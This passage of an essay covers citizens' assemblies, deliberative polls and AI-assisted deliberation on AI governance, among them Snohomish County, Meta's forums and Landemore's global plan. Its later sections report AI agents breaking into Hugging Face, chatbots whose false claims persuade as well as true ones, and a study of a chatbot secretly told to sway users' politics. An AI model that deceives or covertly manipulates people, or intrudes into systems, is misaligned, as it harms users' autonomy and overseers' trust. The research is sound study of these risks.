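The organisers let the members choose which aspects of AI to discuss. Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit how organisations use it, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label certifying that a work was made by a person, and more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting one another. A committee of AI specialists might not have proposed the club and theatre funding, which fits Dewey's argument that the people who live with a problem know how it affects them.

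In a preamble, the members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves. The EPFL AI Center published the report to contribute to political debate. The center's co-director, Marcel Salathé, hoped to repeat the exercise in Switzerland's other language regions, according to the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

Salathé had also given the panel its main introduction to AI, and he spoke again on the second day. Critics could object that whoever briefs a panel can steer it. On average, the members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. Among other things, they proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL, for example, as a possible recipient.

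The members may have agreed with that from the start. In the survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10 per cent trusted technology companies to do so. The members also gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but this is fairly weak evidence, because people new to a subject can notice a biased tone much more easily than a missing argument. Organisers could address the objection better by letting opposing sides choose some of the speakers. They could also brief two panels differently and compare the results, though this would double the cost.

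### A county asks its residents

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has about 870,000 residents. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a civic assembly, another name for a citizens' assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Two council members, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, suggested that it examine the county's own use of AI. Reporters had found officials in two Washington cities using chatbots to draft speeches, contracts and replies to residents. One city worker had prompted an AI tool to steer a software contract towards a particular company.

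Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. According to the League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the programme sent letters to 15,000 random addresses and then used a computer to draw a balanced sample. Members each received 500 dollars for about 40 hours' work over three weekends in May and June 2026.

Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers selected 40 people for the assembly, that 32 came on the first day, and that 29 helped draw up the final recommendations. Accounts of the assembly often give its size as 40. The speakers listed in the article included university researchers, a law professor, a former prime minister of Norway, and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a public procurement company that also supported the article. The chief executive was impressed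 that members asked what happens to their data when somebody buys the company that holds it.

The members voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent support to reach the council. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 recommendations passed. The members wanted humans to make every final decision, the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and residents to have a legal remedy if their data leaks. They also proposed a "human oversight board" of technical experts, county staff and residents. They agreed unanimously on just one recommendation, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

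The high threshold helps with the worry that so few people cannot represent a county. Chance alone can easily shift the result in a random group of 40 by 15 percentage points. But if all the county's residents had gone through the same three weekends and split evenly on a proposal, a random group of 29 would give it the necessary 24 votes only about once in 3,700 tries. The true chance is higher, because the members were volunteers who had listened to the same speakers and to each other. Still, a proposal that clears 80 per cent in such a group probably has majority support among people who have considered it.

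The threshold eliminates even proposals that 70 per cent of members want, so it favours recommendations that few people object to. Members disagreed, for example, about whether the county should be able to replace employees with AI.

Jessica Rhodes, an assembly member, told Sanford that the organisers had been "very dismissive" when people raised the environmental effects of AI. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had a specific question to answer and had to stay focused on it. She told Greene Barrett that the recommendations were easy to implement, partly because they did not include things like banning all data centres. Both women may be right, because a narrow question produces advice that a council can use but also keeps members from discussing some of what worries them most.

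### What became of the recommendations

The Snohomish council had agreed to answer each proposal with reasons. Mead said the council probably could not adopt them all, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. The council received the final report on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026) reports that the council formally recognised the assembly's work. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announced a 2 November discussion with Mead and Nehring, describes the recommendations but no county law based on them.

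Members had worried that the council might not take them seriously, and the experience of other assemblies gives some reason for that worry. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He then rejected some of them, and his government weakened others. In 2021 the convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

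A government with a duty to reply does not have to adopt any recommendation, but journalists and voters can compare its reply with what the panel recommended, and a council that rejects a popular proposal has to explain why in public. No company exercise on AI has given its participants even this modest power.

### How a deliberative poll measures change

An assembly produces recommendations, but it does not always show how far its members moved. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure this. Organisers put the same questions to participants before and after they deliberate, and each person answers privately. The group does not have to agree on anything. A control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating, so that the organisers can allow for whatever else happened in between. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the shares of participants who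 support a proposal before and after, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the same shares for the control group, then

$$\text{effect}=(T_2-T_1)-(C_2-C_1)$$

If support rises from 50 to 60 per cent among participants and from 50 to 53 per cent in the control group, the organisers attribute the seven-point difference to deliberation. That figure is the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the discussion, and the method cannot show which of them caused the change.

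Meta funded the best-documented deliberative poll on AI. In its Community Forum of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should treat their users. Another 1,108 served as the control group. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. An advisory committee checked the briefing before participants considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. Participants talked in small groups by video, using software that managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members to speak. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

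| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Has used ChatGPT or similar: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Views of AI improved by four to nine points in all four countries, and each shift was larger than chance would be likely to produce. But many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two questionnaires, so some of the change may have come from using one rather than from hearing arguments about AI.

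Participants also became more critical of chatbots in some ways. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. People who had never used a chatbot began the weekend more cautious than those who had, and the two groups' views generally moved closer together.

The comparison with the control group may overstate the effect of deliberation. Only 39 per cent of the people the organisers invited to the forum completed it, whereas 74 per cent of the control group filled in the second questionnaire. The people who gave up a weekend were probably more curious about AI. If curious people also warm to AI more quickly, some of the difference between the groups would be due to curiosity rather than deliberation.

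### What Meta did with the answers

Meta chose the countries and the subject. Participants discussed whether a chatbot should say that it is a bot, remember earlier conversations, act like a human or serve as a romantic partner. Meta published the results and promised a further forum (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). A Meta staff member told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its systems, but that "the commitment is very real".

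At the next forum, in October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. They favoured features that a company might want to build anyway. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they supported agents that remember past conversations, provided that users can see and control what the agent keeps. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones, and liked human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

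After complaints, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford planned calls to tell past participants what their work had led to. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, a page the company updated in March 2026, names no product decision that the forum changed. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the idea behind such forums as a right to discuss a policy and to understand the reasons for adopting it. Meta has done much better at letting people discuss its policies than at explaining why it adopted them.

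Meta held another forum in November 2025 on glasses and other wearable devices with built-in AI. Participants weighed the benefits against the data they would have to share (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Stanford also ran a deliberative poll on AI agents for a group of companies that included Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, wanted human oversight where the stakes were high.

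### Anthropic's public constitution and OpenAI's grants

Anthropic's 2023 experiment affected a model more directly. The company trains Claude on a list of written principles that it calls a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution.

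In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues compare the public's constitution for an AI model with Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution and found the two about equally capable, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test.

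Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it made one small, publicly visible change, adding a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

Polis does not let people reply to one another, and nobody briefed the participants or answered their questions. The experiment therefore collected the opinions they already had, which makes it closer to an inventive poll than to a mini-public.

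In May 2023, OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of 100,000 dollars each to run experiments in public deliberation about AI, three days after its founders had promised such experiments. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI suggested questions such as how a chatbot should represent disputed views and when it should criticise public figures, and said the answers would not bind the company for now.

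The ten teams each tried a different method, from video discussions to chatbot interviews, so they did not produce a single public answer. They found that people often changed their minds and that those without good internet access were hard to reach. OpenAI responded by setting up a small team to incorporate public input into its models. In 2025 that team compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and the company changed some of the rules.

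DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, who works on citizens' assemblies. She welcomed the experiments by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI but objected, as Lazar and Pascal had, that the companies set the agenda. She added that the results are only advisory and that some exercises exclude people who know little about AI. She asked whether a process can ever oversee the company that commissions it, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

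So far, the record mostly supports her doubts. Anthropic and OpenAI did change some rules, so the public's answers had some influence. But each company decided which answers to use, and none asked a question whose answer might have required it to stop doing something profitable.

### A question that the panels did not get

These exercises dealt with chatbots, personal agents, glasses and public services, but not with whether anyone should build superintelligence or how fast AI development should go.

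The Swiss panel was free to raise the subject and came closest to it. In the survey beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The panel's preamble says that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". But the members asked politicians to act faster, and none of their proposals would slow AI down. They may still have been unhappy with the pace of AI, because they addressed their proposals to Swiss society and politicians, who have little say over what laboratories in California do.

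In the week of the UK government's AI summit in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data took a smaller British panel of eleven members of the public to events in London. The panel called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among those involved. Its proposal did not cover what that body should decide about superintelligence.

The omission arises because sponsors ask about things they are able and willing to change. A county council cannot slow down OpenAI, and OpenAI has little reason to invite a panel to tell it to stop. A national government, or several together, could ask a panel whether to slow or stop AI development. Landemore's proposal that an assembly set the pace of frontier AI and plans for a worldwide assembly are attempts to fill this gap.

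No panel has yet been asked about superintelligence, so the evidence on public opinion comes from polls. The favourable shifts in Switzerland and in Meta's forum are a poor guide to what a panel would say, because someone who decides over a weekend that a chatbot may remember her conversations has not considered whether AI systems should run companies. Hearing more about superintelligence might reassure people or alarm them. Panel members can move in either direction. In Snohomish County, Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to "just stop everything" and came to understand why others wanted to use AI, while Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who wanted the county to make the most of it, began to think more about fairness.

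Companies can also overstate what participants' answers show. On its page about the 2024 forum, Meta calls the findings helpful "with personal superintelligence on the horizon". The forum's guiding questions were about how agents should interact with users and personalise their services. Wanting an assistant that remembers one's preferences does not imply support for superintelligence.

### Can a few dozen people speak for millions?

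If a government did convene an assembly on superintelligence and the assembly voted for a ban, everyone else would still need a reason to accept the result.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against making a panel's decisions binding. Panel members start out resembling the public, but they spend days learning things the public has not and change their minds, so by the time they vote, they no longer think like the people they represent. If their decision were binding, everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. Mead praised the Snohomish members by saying that they probably knew more about AI than the council members who would vote on their proposals, but by Lafont's argument, that knowledge also made them less representative of the public.

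Her argument resembles Dahl's case against guardianship, since both oppose letting a minority rule because it knows better. An assembly is a much milder form of guardianship, because anyone might be chosen and the members soon return to ordinary life. But as with guardians, voters cannot remove them at the next election.

This argument counts strongly against letting a panel make law, but only weakly against letting it give advice. Ireland combined a panel's advice with a decision by voters fairly well. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, and in 2018 voters approved the change by 66 per cent to 34. The assembly had no binding power, but it showed politicians that ordinary people could discuss abortion calmly and reach a clear view.

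Another objection is that democracy needs organised groups more than it needs panels. Dewey thought of a public as people who share a problem, recognise it and act together on it. An assembly disperses after its last session, so it has no members to mobilise or votes to withhold if the government ignores its report. Unions, churches and parties last for years, and they learn to compromise with opponents because they will have to deal with them again.

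David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how American doctors and scientists designing a formula to allocate donated kidneys gradually had to share the debate with patients and donors' families. The groups wanted different things and took about ten years to agree. Few of them got everything they wanted, but most could accept the result. A panel might have written a sensible formula in three weekends, but the surgeons and patients would have had less reason to stand by it.

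But ten years is a long time in AI. Organised politics also favours people already organised, and the AI industry has money to spend on campaigns. People who may lose their jobs in five years do not yet have a union to represent them. A lottery can bring such people onto a panel, whereas ordinary politics is bad at including them.

Citizens' panels and interested organisations can also work together. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a meeting of interested parties, rather than a mini-public, with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the public. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that one of the meeting's main recommendations was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom. A panel's recommendations would be much harder to ignore if organisations like those at the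 meeting campaigned for them.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

Even a well-run assembly would be the wrong body to make some decisions about AI. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that people tend to treat as one.

Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk to accept for it. These decisions need moral judgement more than technical skill, as Dahl's example of the two defence policies showed, and they benefit from slow discussion.

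Investigating a technical incident is a job for specialists. It has to happen quickly, and some of the details may be dangerous to share. An assembly could not have traced how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Emergencies are harder to assign, because officials have to act within hours but still need public authority. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits beforehand. It might decide, for example, when a government may order a company to shut down a model and how long the order may last. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether officials had kept to those limits, which is the fourth task.

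The division between facts and values is useful, but it is harder to maintain for superintelligence than for most subjects. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, members need some idea of how large it is, and experts disagree enormously about that. If one speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, the members' verdict will depend largely on whom they believe.

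An assembly can handle some disagreement among the speakers it hears. Members can ask each speaker what evidence would change their mind, or recommend a conditional rule, such as a halt if evaluators find a particular ability. Lay people have judged disputed science before, as a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with genetic research in the 1970s. But they need access to the evidence. An assembly reviewing a company's conduct could face redactions like those in METR's study of Anthropic, unless a government gave it the power to demand documents.

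## Proposals for global and AI-assisted deliberation

No single government can change the pace of AI development worldwide, so since 2023 several writers have proposed a global assembly on AI. They expect it to depend on AI systems for translation, summaries and perhaps more. Participants would then be using AI to decide how to govern AI, which is worrying because chatbots can change people's minds.

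### From a global assembly to a plan in three stages

In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed a global assembly that would agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development, and local assemblies that would turn these into policies for their own countries. They wanted the United Nations to commission the process but leave its design to former members of citizens' assemblies and specialists in AI and public participation. Their model was the EU's Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens with a multilingual website that had 5 million visitors.

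Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to OpenAI's grant programme, made a similar case in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023). He feared that a few companies or authoritarian states might control extremely powerful systems, or that everyone might have unrestricted access to them and somebody might cause irreversible harm. Avoiding both could take global agreements, for example on whether developers may release a powerful model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall it afterwards. He suggested that AI companies convene quarterly panels, run by outside organisations, to update the principles in their models. One panel could also choose the question and a larger one answer it, as happens in the German-speaking part of Belgium. That would partly meet the complaint that companies set the agenda.

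Campaigners have since tried to build such institutions. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though it would begin with climate change. A 2026 campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international talks on AI governance.

A worldwide assembly could be relatively small. Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that randomly chosen groups of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions. But hardly anyone would know a member. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 350 members from India and China and only about 40 from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. An American president who disliked the assembly's conclusions could easily tell voters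 that foreigners had written them. Tang proposes adding local venues where everyone else could contribute, which might help people accept the result but would take longer.

By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be enough time to begin with an assembly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposed starting with something faster and improving on it later.

The process would begin by consulting people through chatbots. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month, so their owners could ask a large part of humanity the same questions in the same week. People would tell the chatbot what they wanted AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would then turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI, meaning a short list of widely acceptable principles, and show where regions disagreed. Landemore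 thinks a draft could be ready within months. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

AI systems would then facilitate live online discussions among people around the world. These would take longer to organise, but unlike in a consultation, participants would have to answer one another's arguments. They could also correct the draft and substitute their own reasons for those a model had supplied.

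The slowest stage would take several years. Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier draft. Landemore wants the UN to convene this assembly so that companies do not end up controlling a process they started. If AI developed too quickly for the later stages to finish, there would at least be the earlier draft.

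The draft would have a serious weakness because chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. If support for AI were ten percentage points higher among them than among people in general, a survey of a billion of them would be ten points off, while a random sample of 1,000 would usually be within about three. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is not very reassuring, because American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and Landemore proposes starting with a consultation because there may be little time.

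No court could enforce the finished constitution either. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners can cite against them. She adds that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on computer chips. That might work on a small country, but it would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

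### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Agreeing on what AI is for does not settle how fast companies should build it. In September 2026, soon after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, Landemore and Tang argued that the companies could not simply agree to one. The companies were racing each other, and so were the American and Chinese governments. The fear that China will win is the main argument in the United States against binding regulation, so the race between governments helps keep the race between companies going.

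Landemore and Tang think such a race looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the others do, so only the threat of punishment could stop the race. The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts, but any one can leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

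Suppose there are five AI labs. If all five slow down, each gets a payoff of 4. A lab that races gets 3 whatever the others do, and a lab that slows down while others race gets 0.

| | All four others hold back | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The lab races** | 3 | 3 |

If $P$ is the chance that all four others hold back, holding back pays $4P$ on average. It beats racing only if

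$$4P>3,\quad\text{so}\quad P>0.75$$

A lab that is 90 per cent confident that each rival will hold back, and treats their decisions as independent, puts $P$ at $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent. It should therefore race, even though all five labs would be better off slowing down. At 95 per cent confidence $P$ is about 81 per cent, and the lab should hold back. The threshold is about 93 per cent confidence with five labs and about 97 per cent with ten, so a slowdown gets harder to sustain as more companies reach the frontier.

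Verification can provide the missing confidence. Suppose the lab starts out 90 per cent confident in each rival, and evaluators inside each one would report a breach 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the lab's confidence in that rival should be

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\times0.2}\approx0.98$$

With clean reports on all four rivals, $P$ rises from 66 to about 92 per cent.

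But the lab has to believe the reports. If it suspects that a rival's evaluators would report a breach only 20 per cent of the time, four clean reports raise $P$ to just 71 per cent, and the lab should still race. Landemore and Tang therefore think a slowdown also needs a witness whom all sides trust. Evaluators who work by agreement with a lab and judge it by its own safety thresholds cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. A global citizens' assembly, independent of both labs and governments, is meant to be more credible.

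Fast reporting would also help. If a lab learned of a breach early enough to resume racing and end up with 2 instead of 0, $P$ would only need to exceed 50 per cent, and 90 per cent confidence in each rival would be enough.

All this assumes that racing alone is worth less to a lab than a shared slowdown. If racing alone were worth 5, a lab would do better to race even if it were certain that the others would hold back. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a lab given that assurance would learn only that it could win. Deterring it would require a penalty. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 1.25 to outweigh the extra 1 from racing.

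Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. People who think catastrophe is unlikely have little reason to agree. When Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", he was in effect giving the lone racer a payoff well above 4. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on how dangerous the labs and governments think AI is, and a single lab that sees little danger can prevent a shared slowdown.

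It is also unclear why the witness should be a citizens' assembly. People chosen by lottery have no stake in any lab, but they cannot inspect a data centre themselves, so they would be vouching for inspectors. An international inspectorate, like the one OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023, might do this just as well. Governments could also pressure assembly members from their own countries. Ovadya thought China might accept such assemblies as long as it controlled how its own people heard about them, but that control would make the assemblies less credible as witnesses. An assembly has a stronger claim to choose the pace that inspectors then enforce, because that choice depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

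### What AI can do in a discussion

Most citizens' assemblies have between 50 and 200 members, because each additional member adds to the cost of facilitators, space and pay. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI can take over enough of the work of running deliberations to let many thousands of people take part at little extra cost. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects in which language models summarised what people wrote, searched for statements that many would support, moderated discussions and stood in for absent participants.

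Summarising and translating are the least controversial of these uses. A global assembly could hardly work without translation, and no staff could read a million answers in time. But Enríquez and colleagues warn that models tend to underrepresent minority views in their summaries, partly because those views are rarer in the text the models learned from.

AI systems can also moderate a discussion without contributing opinions. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking what to do about online ads that used faked videos to defraud people. It then chose 447 people to discuss the replies at tables of ten. Tang says the AI only moderated, and that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went further.

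*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle et al., 2023) found that an AI tool that suggested politer wording improved how people felt about political conversations without changing their views on policy. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a common statement from a group's opinions and revises it after criticism. Participants often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators.

In another project, *Generative Social Choice*, GPT-4 wrote new statements on abortion policy and predicted who would support each one. Lazar and Manuali report that 84 per cent of participants thought the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". People on opposite sides received different statements, so this shows that a model can describe people's positions well but not that it can reconcile them.

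### Agents that stand in for citizens

A few researchers have gone further and had AI agents take part in deliberations in people's place. An agent could attend hundreds of discussions that its owner had no time for, or receive confidential information that a company would never give to the public.

In November, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested the idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). They began with simulated citizens, whose agents discussed how to govern large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest point the rules allowed. Real citizens would have disagreed more, so simulated people are a poor way to find out what the public disagrees about. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities, where more money for one meant less for another.

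In the main experiment, 746 Americans used three methods in random order, each on a different topic. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. On a ten-point scale, participants rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9 and using the single model 6.1.

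Anthis and colleagues calculate that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. These percentages come from questionnaires that people filled in after each method. When people compared all three methods on a ten-point scale, agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

Even the people who took part directly were talking to AI agents, so the experiment does not compare agents with a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked whether people would rather send an agent or talk with other humans, opinion split evenly. Some liked having an agent argue for them, but one person complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

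Deliberation is also supposed to change participants' minds, and someone who sends an agent hears less of the argument. But people here changed their preferred budget almost as much after sending an agent (an average of 13.9 percentage points) as after joining the discussion themselves (15.4). Some of the change in both cases is probably inconsistency, since people seldom divide a budget exactly the same way twice.

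Unequal influence looks like a bigger problem. In almost 6,000 further discussions among agents for simulated citizens, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its owner's wishes if the owner had told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific numbers. Agents running on Claude had more influence than agents running on four competing models. Talkative and stubborn people also have more influence in town meetings, but they have to spend their own time there. With agents, anyone who learned which instructions work could use them in every discussion with no extra effort, and people who could afford a better model would have more influence. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

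### Do these tools serve democracy?

Lazar and Manuali doubt that improving these tools would make decisions more democratic. They argue that some parts of democracy have value apart from the decisions they produce, and that people should not automate those parts. By this argument, even perfect prediction of someone's vote would not justify letting a model cast it.

They also argue that people with conflicting interests need a procedure that is fair and open to inspection. The loser of an election can demand a recount, but there is no equivalent way to check how a language model weighed thousands of comments to produce a summary. This lack of a check matters more where money and power are already unequal, because people on the losing side have good reason to suspect whoever controls the model.

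Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models well away from formal decisions. They are more hopeful about the public sphere, where models could help people find information, form groups and hold politicians to account. Enríquez and colleagues accept this boundary and want AI to assist citizens without deciding for them. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels similarly criticise simulations that replace citizens' participation.

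Landemore's consultation is only just on the right side of this boundary. Its draft would bind nobody, and a later assembly could reject it. But the author of a first draft usually has a lot of influence over the final text, because everyone else starts by amending it. A more cautious plan would let models translate and sort the answers but leave the writing to people.

### Using AI to decide how to govern AI

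Ovadya wrote in 2023 that it made sense to be cautious about using AI to govern AI, but that governance might not keep up with the technology otherwise. Some circularity of this kind is harmless, as when people discuss telephone regulation over the telephone, which passes on every word. But a model that condenses a million answers into ten pages has to leave out nearly all of what people wrote.

Landemore recognises that the model might do this in a biased way. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, a long-running study of what people in many countries believe. Some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. The companies that own the models also have an interest in the result, since the new rules would apply to them. Even without intending to cheat, a company might train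 a model that treats a demand to stop building AI as too extreme for a consensus draft.

She suggests having several models debate the draft, so that they leave a record of the positions they took and dropped. She concedes that a small number of labs would still control them all. The models' agreement would also be weak evidence if they made the same mistakes.

People can check a summary more directly, by reading some of the answers. If a model summarised 100,000 answers and staff read 1,000 of them at random, an argument made by only three people in every 1,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. Staff could then see whether the model had left it out. Checking a summary therefore takes little work, and the model's greater capability gives it only a limited advantage over the people checking it.

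This check would not work if the chatbot had influenced people before they answered, because their original answers would already be slanted and a summary could reflect them accurately.

### How persuasive chatbots are

The best evidence that chatbots could influence people in this way comes from experiments that researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions first released in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how much each group of humans changed participants' agreement, compared with a non-political chat, and how much more AI changed it.

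| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

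AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they gave more information. They replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

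Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Those participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to influence people during ordinary use.

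The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers told it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation over the next eight weeks. At the end, some people who had used an unmodified chatbot had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

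The eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. Counted as votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

The two studies agree about what happens when someone discusses a policy with a persuasive chatbot, but such conversations are rare in everyday life. The researchers chose basic income, a subject close to work and money, and later added news stories and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to mention it. The chatbot still raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned.

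Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion changed the views of the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, so the low number of people reached explains only a factor of about two in the difference and leaves a factor of about five. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many people had also read them days or weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation had only just ended. Arguing harder or more often might have changed more minds, but people would have noticed. Even the restrained version made users rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and less worth recommending.

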